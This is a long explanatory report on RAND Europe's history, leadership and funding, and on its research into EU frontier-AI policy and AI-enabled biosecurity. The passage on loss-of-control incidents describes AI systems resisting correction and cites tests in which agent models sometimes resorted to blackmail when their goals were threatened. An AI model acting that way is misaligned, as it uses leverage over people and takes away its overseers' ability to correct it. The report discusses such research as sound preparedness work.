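# RAND Europe: its leadership and its work on AI governance, biosecurity and defence

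## What RAND Europe is and who has led it

RAND Europe is a nonprofit policy research organisation with offices in Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague. Its parent is RAND, an American nonprofit in Santa Monica, California, which has done research for the US Air Force since 1946 and now also studies schools, health care and much else. RAND Europe does the same kind of work for European clients, which it says are governments, NGOs, foundations and private organisations. It says its methods range from large-scale data analysis to scenario planning and policy games. It studies artificial intelligence (AI) along with many other subjects, including health care, education, employment and defence. In a job advertisement with a July 2025 deadline, RAND Europe said it had approximately 190 staff of 22 nationalities and carried out more than 200 projects a year.

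### From Delft to Cambridge

Hans Pung, the current president, described RAND Europe's early history in a speech it published in June 2022 for its thirtieth anniversary. The organisation began in 1992 as the European-American Center for Policy Analysis, with a few rooms at the technical university in Delft, in the Netherlands. It became RAND Europe five years later. It also bought a transport economics consultancy in The Hague, which had a small office in Cambridge.

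Transport dominated RAND Europe's early work. According to RAND's *Annual Report 2002* (2003), it had offices in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, and about two thirds of its major clients were transport bodies such as ministries, railways and airports. Its researchers forecast freight and passenger traffic for the European Union and wrote guidelines for evaluating Portugal's decriminalisation of drugs. The closest work to today's AI research was the Information Society programme, which studied how computing and communications were changing work and daily life, as well as threats such as cyberterrorism.

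RAND Europe moved its headquarters to Cambridge in 2006, and two of its presidents have given different but compatible accounts of the move. Pung said the Cambridge office had grown enough for RAND Europe to consolidate its operations there. Jonathan Grant, who became president in June 2006, wrote in his curriculum vitae that he took over after the Leiden headquarters had closed and had to recruit a new operations team from scratch, including a finance director. Only Grant's account shows that the organisation came close to starting again.

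RAND Europe opened a Brussels office in 2008. José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, attended the opening, and RAND (2008) named Constantijn van Oranje-Nassau, a senior RAND researcher, as head of the office. Barroso linked RAND Europe's research to the Commission's goal of better and less burdensome regulation. After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, RAND Europe turned the branch into an international nonprofit association, which, Pung said, allowed it to keep working for clients in the EU. RAND's *Netherlands* page dates its new Dutch office to 2024, eighteen years after the old headquarters there closed.

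RAND Europe is one organisation with three legal bodies. RAND Europe (UK) CIC, in Cambridge, is a Community Interest Company, a British legal form for businesses that exist to serve the public, with limits on payouts to owners. RAND Europe (EU) AISBL, in Brussels, is a Belgian association. Stichting RAND Europe NL, in The Hague, is a nonprofit foundation under Dutch law. As of July 2026, Pung headed all three, as president in Cambridge and secretary-general in Brussels and The Hague.

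### The presidents

John Van Oudenaren, a senior RAND researcher, directed its European office in Delft at some point before he joined the Library of Congress in 1996, according to Zugang gestalten's *Biography John Van Oudenaren*. He had also served on the US State Department's policy planning staff. It is unclear when his term at Delft began or who ran the organisation between his departure and 2000.

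David Gompert took over as president in 2000. He had been a vice president of RAND and had directed its National Defense Research Institute for seven years. Before that, he had handled Europe and Eurasia on President George H. W. Bush's National Security Council staff. He later advised the Coalition Provisional Authority in Iraq, and for part of 2010 he was acting Director of National Intelligence, the US president's chief intelligence adviser. These details come from a biography published by a US congressional commission on China, USCC's *The Honorable David Gompert, Senior Fellow, RAND Corporation* (2014), which dates the end of his presidency to 2003. According to RAND's annual report, Martin van der Mandele assumed the post on 1 January 2003.

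Van der Mandele had been a senior fellow at RAND's headquarters in Santa Monica, according to Aviation Week's *Rand Europe*, and he ran the organisation from Leiden. It is less certain when he left, but he may well have stayed until the move to Cambridge, since the next confirmed president is Grant, from June 2006.

Grant was a health researcher with a doctorate in medicine-related research from the University of London. Before joining RAND Europe in 2002, he was head of policy at the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of biomedical research. King's College London's *Professor Jonathan Grant* page confirms that he was president from June 2006 to October 2012 and credits him with doubling the organisation's activity. His curriculum vitae gives figures of about 80 staff and about £6 million in revenue, each twice what it had been five years before. RAND gave the same staff figure when he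 stepped down. He also set up a health services research centre with the University of Cambridge in 2010, and replaced RAND Europe's charity and trading arm with the Community Interest Company.

Pung succeeded Grant on 1 October 2012. He had already served as acting president for seven months in 2011, while Grant was on secondment to the parent organisation. RAND (2012) announced that Grant would stay on as a researcher. Grant left in 2014 to direct the Policy Institute at King's College London, and later founded a consultancy on the social impact of universities.

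Pung studied mathematics at the US Military Academy at West Point and took further degrees at Oxford in mathematical modelling and modern history. He served as a US Army engineer officer in Britain, South Korea and Germany, and led the emergency power team at the Pentagon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He joined RAND in 2002 as a policy analyst, according to *Hans Pung*, a profile by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, and rose through the defence and security programme. Under him the staff has more than doubled again, from 80 to about 190. The Belgian association, the new Dutch office and the first organised fundraising also date from his presidency. He has been president for fourteen years, more than twice as long as Grant was.

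### Research groups, senior staff and advisers

In mid-2025, RAND Europe had four research groups under its president: Science and Emerging Technology; Health and Care; Education, Employment and Skills; and Defence, Security and Justice. The first and last matter most for AI. Science and Emerging Technology does most of the civilian work on AI policy, including work by Salil Gunashekar and Sana Zakaria on biosecurity. Defence, Security and Justice does the military work, and RAND Europe's *Research Staff* page lists James Black as the group's deputy director.

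RAND Europe was also creating a Data Science Lab in 2025. It planned to bring together 10 to 15 quantitative researchers who had been spread across the four groups, to work on machine learning, statistics, simulation and software for the rest of the organisation. Candidates to lead the lab had to be UK nationals eligible for high-level security clearance, which suggests that some of its work would be sensitive.

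Ruth Harris, Executive Director for National Security and Data Science, is the most senior figure on the security side. She leads around 100 researchers, according to Delphi Forum's *Ruth Harris*, an undated speaker biography from a conference in Greece. That would be roughly half of RAND Europe's staff of about 190. Harris spent 25 years in the Royal Air Force, with tours in Afghanistan and Iraq and posts at NATO headquarters, and had been at RAND Europe for seven years when the biography appeared. Her subjects include deterrence, supply chains, critical minerals and competition between great powers.

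A nine-member Impact and Innovation Board gives RAND Europe's leadership outside advice on mission, priorities and long-term goals, according to the organisation's *Impact and Innovation Board* page. Its members include George Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO who led the United Kingdom's Strategic Defence Review; Simon McDonald, a former head of the British diplomatic service; and Lene Oddershede, chief scientific officer of the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark. Science|Business' *Máire Geoghegan-Quinn recruited to RAND Europe advisory board* reported that Geoghegan-Quinn, a former EU research commissioner, had joined an earlier board that already included another former commissioner, László Andor.

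Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, was on RAND Europe's advisory board in 2002, the same year he became the first person from outside the United States to join RAND's board of trustees. He now sits on the Impact and Innovation Board, and was still a RAND trustee in April 2026.

### RAND Europe and RAND's American divisions

Jason Matheny is president and chief executive of RAND as a whole, which readers often confuse with RAND Europe because of the shared name. RAND's *Leadership* page for 2026 lists seven research divisions under him, including one for health, one for the US Army, and Project AIR FORCE, which is RAND's oldest line of work. RAND Europe is not one of the seven divisions.

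Global and Emerging Risks is the American division that deals most with advanced AI. Matan Chorev, a former State Department official, became its head on 12 March 2026, a year after joining as deputy director (RAND, 2026). The division contains the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) and a separate centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence. RAND's undated *Staff* page for CAST lists Sella Nevo as founding director, with separate heads under him for AI policy, AI security, biorisk and the overlap of AI and biology.

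People have nonetheless long worked across the boundary. In 2002 RAND's National Security Research Division, another American unit, worked with RAND Europe to advise defence planners in Germany, Britain, Sweden, Italy and Lithuania. That year's annual report lists John Birkler and John Schank as co-authors of two studies, one of Royal Navy destroyers under RAND Europe and one on paying for aircraft carriers under the American division. The 2025 job advertisement listed liaising with technical experts in "RAND US" as a duty of the head of the new Data Science Lab.

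A researcher can therefore be employed by the company in Cambridge and still contribute to a project that CAST runs from the United States. Maximilian Negele and others on the frontier AI team work close to the boundary between the two organisations. RAND does not say on either organisation's page who pays for a European researcher's time on a CAST project or who directs the work. A report by a Cambridge author is not automatically a RAND Europe report, and the credit line on each publication is the best available guide to which organisation produced it.

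### Funding and independence

Most of RAND Europe's money comes from commissioned studies. Clients often choose who will do the research through a competition, and the fee they pay covers the researchers' time. Gifts are a smaller and newer source. In his anniversary speech, Pung said that RAND Europe had just set up a function to receive charitable donations and had received its first philanthropic gifts in 2022. It has since appointed a head of philanthropy, Chris Lazenby, whom its support staff page lists along with a finance director, Kerin Sequeira.

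"First" needs a qualification. RAND's annual report for 2002 lists major donors to RAND Europe in six entries, and every donor was either Gompert, who gave jointly with his wife, or a member of one of the organisation's own boards. Pung most likely meant the first gifts under the new arrangement, or to the present legal bodies. Either way, seeking money from outside foundations is different from collecting it from board members.

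The clearest revenue figure is Grant's, £6 million for the early 2010s. At the same revenue per head, 190 staff would bring in about £14 million, though this crude estimate ignores more than a decade of inflation. The Brussels association is listed in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that seek to influence the EU institutions.

There is a serious case that this model puts independence at risk. A client chooses the question, may be the subject of the research, and decides afterwards whether to commission more. The 2002 client list shows RAND Europe advising transport ministries on the conflict between mobility and the environment while also doing research for airports and airlines, which had a large stake in how governments resolved that conflict. Thin margins make it harder to offend a good customer, and Grant wrote that his presidency was the only sustained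 period of profit in the organisation's first 25 years. The pressure also reaches individual researchers. In its 2025 advertisement for a head of data science, RAND Europe asked for success in "business development and client relationships" as well as technical depth.

Donor funding raises a related problem. By paying for research on one danger from AI and not another, a foundation helps determine which research teams exist. It can therefore affect what policymakers hear about without changing any team's conclusions.

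RAND Europe's answer rests on its nonprofit status, peer review and the wide publication of its results. It has no shareholders who could gain from a convenient finding, and outside experts can check its published reports. It can also point to conclusions that a government would not welcome, such as when its researchers judged the objectives of Portugal's drug strategy, a flagship reform, to be abstract and open to diverse interpretations. Gifts can also give researchers more freedom, because they can pay for research on questions that no ministry wants to ask.

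These protections are real but limited. Peer reviewers are good at catching weak methods but much less able to notice that a client left out an awkward question. Publication protects only work that can be published, and the 2025 advertisement listed experience of "classified or highly sensitive projects" as desirable. Outsiders cannot check that part of the work. For the published part, readers do best to check who paid for each study and whether the funder had a stake in the result.

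The complaint that RAND depends on a single military funder applies to parts of the American organisation but not to RAND Europe. In 2002 the US Army funded the research of RAND's Arroyo Center, and the US Air Force funded that of Project AIR FORCE, whose steering group consisted of Air Force generals. In the same year RAND Europe had more than twenty major clients in several countries and no comparable military sponsor. It depends on winning new contracts, many of them from European governments and institutions.

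Another concern, specific to RAND Europe, is that it advises European governments on security and regulation but has an American parent. James Thomson, RAND's chief executive, chaired RAND Europe in 2002 and 2008, and three of its five known heads had earlier served in the US government or army. Its defenders can reply that the staff is multinational, that the Belgian and Dutch bodies are legally European, and that access to American expertise is a large part of what clients are buying. That reply is persuasive on most subjects, but weaker where European and American interests diverge, as they can over the regulation of American AI companies.

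## Frontier AI and EU policy: who leads the work and what it argues

European and American interests diverge most visibly over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies build most of these models, and European firms and governments depend on them. A small team from RAND Europe and the American centre CAST studies what the EU should do about that dependence. The team argues that AI able to match people at most cognitive work could plausibly arrive by 2040, and that Europe is not ready and needs a plan and far more computing capacity.

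### Who has led the work

Patricia Paskov helped launch CAST's EU AI policy workstream, according to her undated RAND profile. She now works on the science of evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do. Two of her 2025 papers apply this science to EU policy. One suggests how to make evaluations of general-purpose models more rigorous, and the other proposes an EU task force to set standards for these evaluations.

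Maximilian Negele led the European work when its best-known reports came out. He trained as an economist at Oxford and had worked at the Boston Consulting Group and the Centre for the Governance of AI. He told Jahangir (2026), in the Tech Policy Press podcast *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, that he left RAND in mid-2026. One reason was to work on *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario of European decline that he wrote with seven other people. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Maximilian Negele* page lists him as a doctoral affiliate there and a founder-in-residence at Forethought.

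Afek Shamir co-wrote three of Negele's four RAND publications. His RAND page also lists 2026 papers on public procurement as a tool of AI governance and on table-top exercises about AI safety and cyber misuse.

Around the turn of 2026, RAND Europe advertised for a Research Leader to run its European frontier AI policy team, which Sana Zakaria oversees. According to the *Research Leader* advertisement, the job was in the Science and Emerging Technology group, which had 30 researchers at the time and close ties to CAST. The remit went well beyond the EU AI Act, covering the EU institutions and European governments, including the British one. RAND Europe wanted the team to "cause policy improvements rather than just outputs". That is a reasonable aim for a policy institute, but also a reason to check the evidence behind the team's recommendations carefully.

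### From the AI Act to computing power

RAND's earlier work on EU law was written for American readers. A 2024 series examined what the United States could learn from the EU AI Act, which had just come into force. The series is now mostly of historical interest, because the EU has since added a Code of Practice for general-purpose models and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the team's longest report, states that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all signed the Code by late 2025. Paskov's proposed task force addresses a problem from this later stage: regulators cannot compare companies' test results until they agree on how to test.

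In July 2025 Shamir and Negele turned to compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) answered a European Commission consultation on the planned act. It started from an estimate that the EU held 4.8% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, compared with 74.4% for the United States and 14.1% for China. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of AI supercomputers and counts government machines more fully than private ones. Private companies own most of the large American sites, so the EU's true share may well be lower.

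Shamir and Negele made four recommendations:

- The EU should stop trying to control every layer of the technology and aim for "strategic indispensability". By hosting infrastructure that others need, it could bargain for continued access to chips and models.
- It should set its compute target as a share of world capacity, for example 15% by 2030. The Commission was aiming to triple the EU's own data-centre capacity, which would leave Europe's share unchanged if everyone else tripled theirs too.
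- It should create special compute zones in energy-rich places such as France and the Nordic countries, where one authority would approve qualifying projects within a fixed period, perhaps 120 days.
- It should protect strategic data centres against sabotage and theft by hostile states. Better security might also persuade Washington to release more advanced chips.

The submission contains no original research, and philanthropic donors, among them Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, helped pay for it.

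The bargaining argument is the most contentious part. Negele told Jahangir that sovereignty depends on whether somebody else can suddenly take away what you rely on. He argued that if much of the world's compute were in Europe, Europe could threaten to shut it down when Washington restricted access to models, even if American companies owned it. Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, replied on the same podcast that Europeans had once wrongly believed that buying Russian energy made conflict too costly for Russia. She also calculated that meeting the 15% target, which *Europe 2031* repeats for 2031, would take extra electricity equal to everything Germany consumed in 2024.

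Events in 2026 supported Negele's diagnosis more than his remedy. Within days of the scenario's release in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, which the scenario had predicted for 2029. Access resumed on 1 July, but the episode showed that an ally can lose access suddenly. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) reports that in January the House of Representatives had also passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote use of American technology. It is much less certain that a European threat to switch off data centres would deter such moves, because European users would lose the same machines. The more dependable benefit of having chips in Europe is that they could keep running openly available models after an American company had withdrawn its own.

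The Commission has since published its proposal for the Act. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the proposal would create four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for more sensitive public uses, and would still let American cloud companies expand in Europe. That is compatible with Shamir and Negele's view that Europe does not need to own everything.

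### The case for preparing for AGI

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* appeared in December 2025 under RAND Europe's name. CAST and the nonprofit Centre for Future Generations did the research together. Negele and Daan Juijn led the eleven authors, who define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people do.

The paper draws on about 300 sources reviewed between July and November 2025 and concludes that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, "or even earlier". This window is a judgement, not a calculation, and is based on two kinds of evidence. The first is published forecasts, which vary widely. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by the 2040s, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds by 2031. A 2023 review by the research group Epoch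 AI found an 8% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030 and 27% by 2050 when it combined formal models, and 25% and 57% when it combined people's overall judgements.

Under the formal models, the chance of AGI by 2040 is below 27%. The window fits the judgement-based forecasts much better. Negele and colleagues acknowledge this spread and claim only that early AGI is likely enough to deserve serious attention from policymakers.

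They also examine what could slow progress. Since 2020, developers have increased the compute used to train leading models about fivefold a year and the data 3.6-fold. Better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months. Together, these gains in compute and algorithms increase "effective compute" roughly fifteenfold a year. A shortage of electricity could slow this growth, since AI data centres may need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's entire power capacity. Investors could also lose patience. Good human-written text is running short, though models can now learn from their own attempts at problems when software can check the answers. The authors found nothing that would clearly stop progress before AGI, but this does not show that present methods will produce AGI, and they acknowledge that it may need several conceptual breakthroughs.

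Progress in 2026 has been at least as fast as the authors expected. They cited a finding by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the length of software task an agent can complete half the time doubles every seven months. On that trend, agents would manage month-long tasks by 2031. By December 2026 they often finished work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2025 the best models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and models have since solved research problems that had been open for decades. The report's examples of AI failure, such as a model that could not reliably run a small vending machine business, come from an earlier generation of models. The words "or even earlier" therefore deserve more weight than they seemed to in 2025. But nobody yet knows how quickly AI will master work that depends on unwritten knowledge or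 months of planning, and the definition of AGI includes a great deal of such work.

### Three tests of preparedness

Negele and colleagues found Europe's preparedness inadequate on all three of their criteria: whether governments understand what is happening, whether Europe has the resources and leverage to respond, and whether its strategies are coherent and well funded.

The report's section on understanding presents Britain's AI Security Institute as the model. The institute began with £100 million and recruited leading researchers within three months, helped by exemptions from civil service pay rules. The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, started with €46 million and has no mandate for defence or national security. Germany had no equivalent institute. This is the report's most convincing section, because the remedy is cheap and would be worth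 having even if AGI never came.

European models trailed the best American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, though that estimate depends heavily on one French company, Mistral. Its best model scored 75.3% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI had reached $10 billion in annualised revenue by June 2025, while Mistral earned $30 million in the whole of 2024. Europe's share of compute was about 5%, based on the same incomplete dataset as the figure in the Cloud Act response. EU start-ups attracted around 6% of global investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024, and industrial electricity in the EU cost 158% more than in the United States in 2023.

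Europe's one unmatched asset is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could use it as leverage against the United States, because ASML relies on American technology and Europe relies on American protection.

The EU's InvestAI programme promised €200 billion, of which only about €7 billion was new public money. Its five planned AI "gigafactories" would together hold about 500,000 advanced chips by 2027 or 2028, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025.

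The paper's single recommendation is that the president of the European Commission should commission an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. A lead author of similar standing would have about six months, a small team paid well above EU salary scales, and freedom to reach unwelcome conclusions. The report would cover economic gains and sovereignty, the resilience of European societies, and international stability. Its lead author would also have to set out which decisions belong to the EU and which to national governments. Draghi could largely avoid that question because the EU already has strong powers over economic policy.

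### Pooling Europe's computers

In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) asked whether Europe could train frontier models without a giant data centre. The report, Negele's last at RAND, came out on 16 July 2026, just after he had announced his departure.

In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process a slice of the data, then combine their corrections to the model before starting the next step. These constant exchanges require extremely fast connections, so developers have had to put the chips on one site. Distributed training makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each data centre trains its own copy of the model for perhaps several hundred steps. The sites then share a summary of their changes, average them, and start the next round from the result. *AI Factories* (2025) lists DiLoCo, a method that works this way, among recent advances. In an example from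 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), twenty data centres with 5,000 H100 chips each could replace one with 100,000.

One drawback is that the copies diverge between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computing. Each site must also be large enough to hold and train a full copy, unless engineers split the model itself across sites, which again requires fast connections. Most of the evidence in mid-2025 came from small academic experiments, though researchers expected the method to work at large scale.

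Andersson Lipcsey and Negele think that spreading computing across several data centres would help Europe most with electricity and politics. Power companies are more willing to supply several modest sites than one that needs gigawatts, and applications can proceed in several countries' queues at the same time. More countries would also get a data centre, which makes agreement easier. To prepare, they want the EU to map spare grid capacity and fibre links, approve a list of sites in advance and harmonise permits.

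Distributed training cannot give Europe the chips it lacks. At the start of 2026 Europe had working capacity equal to about 123,000 H100s, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. If Europe builds everything confirmed or likely, it will have about 3.2 million by 2030, and the United States at least 19.4 million. The American lead would shrink from about elevenfold to sixfold, but the absolute gap would grow from 1.3 million to more than 16 million. Europe would have only 14% of the two regions' combined capacity, so it would miss a 15% share of the world total. Distributed training would help Europe use the chips it has, but it offers no way to overtake the United States, where companies are investing in it as well.

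Negele and colleagues suggested that Europe could develop technology for verifying international agreements on AI. Verification would be harder if developers can spread a training run over many small sites, because inspectors would have to watch all of them.

### When control fails

Governments would face a more urgent version of that problem if an AI system began to act outside human control. RAND Europe's 2025 report on loss-of-control incidents covers how governments and developers should prepare for these emergencies. The AGI report distinguishes sudden loss of control, in which a system pursues harmful goals and resists correction, from gradual loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer supervise it. Emergency plans suit the sudden form much better, because the gradual form has no obvious moment to raise the alarm.

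So far, the evidence comes mainly from experiments. In tests by Anthropic, models acting as agents sometimes resorted to blackmail when their goals were threatened. Sceptics can fairly object that officials would be planning for an incident that nobody has seen and whose form nobody can predict, but the same was true of many emergencies that governments do plan for. Deciding in advance who has authority to act also requires few resources. The EU has particular reason to do so, because the AI Office has no security mandate and national vetoes can delay a collective response. Negele and colleagues ask whether agreed triggers, such as a model working unaided on month-long tasks, should activate faster procedures.

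### Is AGI too uncertain to plan for?

Kaltheuner made the best case against organising policy around one vision of the future. She was criticising *Europe 2031*, but much of her argument also applies to the AGI report. For frontier AI to determine Europe's future, larger models must keep improving, the leaders must keep their advantage, most of the profit must go to them, and customers must find the best model worth its extra cost. If these four assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only about a quarter. If models instead became interchangeable, Europe would gain more from open markets in which customers can easily switch supplier. Huge public spending on data centres, which voters already dislike, would then look like a poor investment.

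Negele conceded that governments should prepare for several futures, and added that compute would still matter if models became interchangeable, because it determines how much anyone can run them. The AGI report also makes part of Kaltheuner's argument, as it warns that hundreds of billions of euros spent on infrastructure could be wasted if the technology changes direction. Uncertainty is a much stronger reason to delay irreversible spending than to delay analysis. The Centre for Future Generations has partly answered the objection by testing twenty policy options against five AI futures.

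### Adoption or the frontier?

Others think Europe should leave the frontier to the Americans and concentrate on using AI well. *From Regulatory Superpower to Innovation Engine* (2026) says Europe has already lost the race to build general-purpose models. It cites Mario Mariniello, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, who favours a strategy "below the frontier". This view has some historical support, since the countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies were often those that spread them fastest. Europe also has plenty of room to improve, as only 13.5% of EU firms, and 11% of small ones, reported using AI in 2024. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* criticises the EU for concentrating its money on infrastructure while its efforts to promote adoption remain scattered.

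The cost of catching up strengthens this case. Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*, reports an estimate of roughly €800 billion for the first three years of a serious attempt, four times the whole InvestAI target. But adoption alone would increase Europe's dependence, as Kaltheuner also fears, because every firm that builds on an American model accepts its owner's prices and terms. That concern is hard to dismiss after June 2026. A sensible policy would promote adoption while keeping alternatives available for the most sensitive uses, which is close to the aim of the Commission's four tiers. Negele and colleagues leave open whether Europe should build frontier models at all.

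### Would another report help?

The easiest criticism of the AGI report is that it asks for another report. It acknowledges that a year after Draghi reported, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of his 383 recommendations. It defends the proposal with three arguments: mistakes on this scale would be expensive, AGI would affect too many policy areas for piecemeal decisions, and Draghi changed the terms of debate even where governments did not act. The last argument is the weakest, because a better debate is worth little if AGI arrives before governments make decisions.

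A group convened by the German economist Monika Schnitzer wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) between May and September, so the six-month timetable was realistic. Its contributors include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The group took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions, and the industry experts it consulted had no vote. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, the group adopted a target of 15% of global AI computing capacity by 2030, the figure Shamir and Negele had given as an example a year earlier.

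The strategy goes further than the AGI report by detailing how to carry out its recommendations. But it excludes adoption, military AI and the distribution of AI's gains, all of which Negele and colleagues wanted their proposed report to address. It also did not have a mandate from the Commission, which they considered essential.

The closest thing to an official equivalent came on 30 November 2026, when Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's envoy for industrial AI, presented a plan alongside Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. It contains ten measures for the period to 2030, six priority sectors and proposals for reforming taxes and the welfare state, according to Gaveas (2026), in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*. Snabe said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months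 to catch up with US and China* (2026). If the Commission had taken up the AGI report's proposal at once, it could have had an answer by the summer and about five more months to act on it.

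## AI and biosecurity: who leads the work and what it argues

RAND Europe's biosecurity work deals mostly with software that laboratories already use and the companies that sell them DNA, whereas the AGI report is about preparing Europe for AI that may still be years away. Its biosecurity researchers worry about accidents as well as deliberate attacks. They argue that governments should monitor AI tools trained on biological data, test the most worrying ones, and make DNA suppliers check what they sell and to whom. The case for checking DNA sales is the strongest because it depends least on how capable the AI tools turn out to be.

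### Who leads the work

Sana Zakaria is an author of all three main publications: a risk index of biological AI tools, the proceedings of a workshop in Paris, and a cost–benefit analysis of DNA screening. She has a doctorate in molecular and neurobiology from King's College London. According to *Sana Zakaria*, an EBRC profile from her time as a Research Leader, she evaluated a pilot programme on Britain's genetic surveillance of pathogens and worked with the Ministry of Defence on tracing biological agents to their source. She also sat on a scientific group advising on the Biological Weapons Convention.

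By August 2026 Sana Zakaria was Director, Emerging Technology and Resilience, according to RAND Europe's *Frontiers of Technology Hub* page. She also oversees CAST's team in Europe, according to *Dr Sana Zakaria*, an undated CSaP profile still online that month. The profile uses older names for both her job and CAST, so the claim may predate her current post. But the job advertisement from around the turn of 2026 also put the frontier AI policy team under her.

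Salil Gunashekar is deputy director of the Science and Emerging Technology group and directs an observatory on quantum technology. The Frontiers of Technology Hub lists him and Zakaria as its leaders, though he co-wrote none of the three publications. The hub studies AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, and how they combine. Its recent clients and collaborators include the British Foreign Office, Microsoft and the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

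An undated RAND staff page lists Steph Guerra as head of AI and biology at CAST, the American centre, and Henry Willis as its head of biorisk and resilience. Guerra previously worked at the White House science office, according to NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*.

### Why biological tools differ from chatbots

AI-enabled biological tools predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. Some help chemists find drugs, and others predict how a virus may mutate. In webinar slides titled *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) argued that rules for chatbots suit these tools poorly. Chatbot developers rely on content filters and on training models to refuse harmful requests. They also need huge amounts of computing power, which governments can restrict through export controls on chips. Many biological tools need only modest computing power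 and public data, and once a developer has released one openly, nobody can recall the copies.

John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI reached a similar conclusion in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, writing that these tools may be more dangerous than chatbots and would probably need a separate policy.

That division is becoming less clear. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that scientists will soon ask AI agents their questions, and the agents will run a set of specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Tools that only specialists can operate today might then be useful to many more people.

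### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and CLTR published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025 to show governments which tools to examine first. The researchers defined eight categories of tools, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen properties. They found 1,131 tools, 890 of them in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches.

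They judged that 367 of these might have frontier capabilities, and chose 57 that covered a wide range of tasks, designs and potential misuses. They then assessed each tool's capabilities for misuse, its maturity and how easily people could obtain it, and combined the results into a single score.

The researchers rated 13 of the 57 tools (23%) "Red" and recommended action on them. They rated another 15 "Amber", meaning officials should consider action case by case, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Over 60% of the Red tools were open source, so at least eight of the 13 could no longer be withdrawn. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, which limits what any one government could do about them.

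The widely cited 23% figure appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Fattahi (2026) summarised as finding misuse potential in 23% of high-performing biological tools. But the researchers picked the 57 tools for variety, not at random, so the figure does not show how common dangerous tools are, and a different shortlist could have produced a very different percentage.

Outsiders also cannot check individual scores. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index does not name the tools on its final list. Withholding the names is reasonable, because publishing them would show malicious users which tools to look for, but readers must therefore take the ratings largely on trust.

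### The Paris workshop

RAND Europe and RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division held a workshop with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 25 experts from government, industry and research answered questionnaires beforehand and then discussed risk thresholds, research priorities and ways to cooperate. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) published the results that September in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*.

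The most useful idea was for governments and developers to agree in advance on "if–then" rules that set which measurable sign of danger should trigger which safeguard. They could then act before anyone had fully quantified the risk. The index could supply some of the signs.

According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, participants proposed eight actions:

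- form flexible "coalitions of the willing";
- find focal points for cooperation, for example in the World Health Organization;
- improve coordination between government agencies;
- write international safety standards;
- use scenarios to plan ahead;
- explain risks clearly to different audiences;
- pay for better risk measurement and safe places to test tools;
- weigh scientific progress against risk reduction.

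Most of these are easy to agree with but hard to act on, since they do not specify who should pay or what level of danger should trigger a response. The participants were specialists invited by the organisers, so their agreement is weak evidence of wider support.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

The screening analysis is much more specific and concerns orders for synthetic nucleic acids, the custom DNA and RNA that laboratories routinely buy to develop vaccines, diagnostics and crops. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. European law does not require screening. Five companies in a consortium committed to screening account for nearly half of the world's gene synthesis revenue, but screening among smaller suppliers is inconsistent or unknown.

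*Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (Zakaria, Franchi and colleagues, March 2026) compares three ways to extend screening. The EU could issue voluntary guidance, make screening a condition of its research funding, or require it by law, as the Commission proposed in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025.

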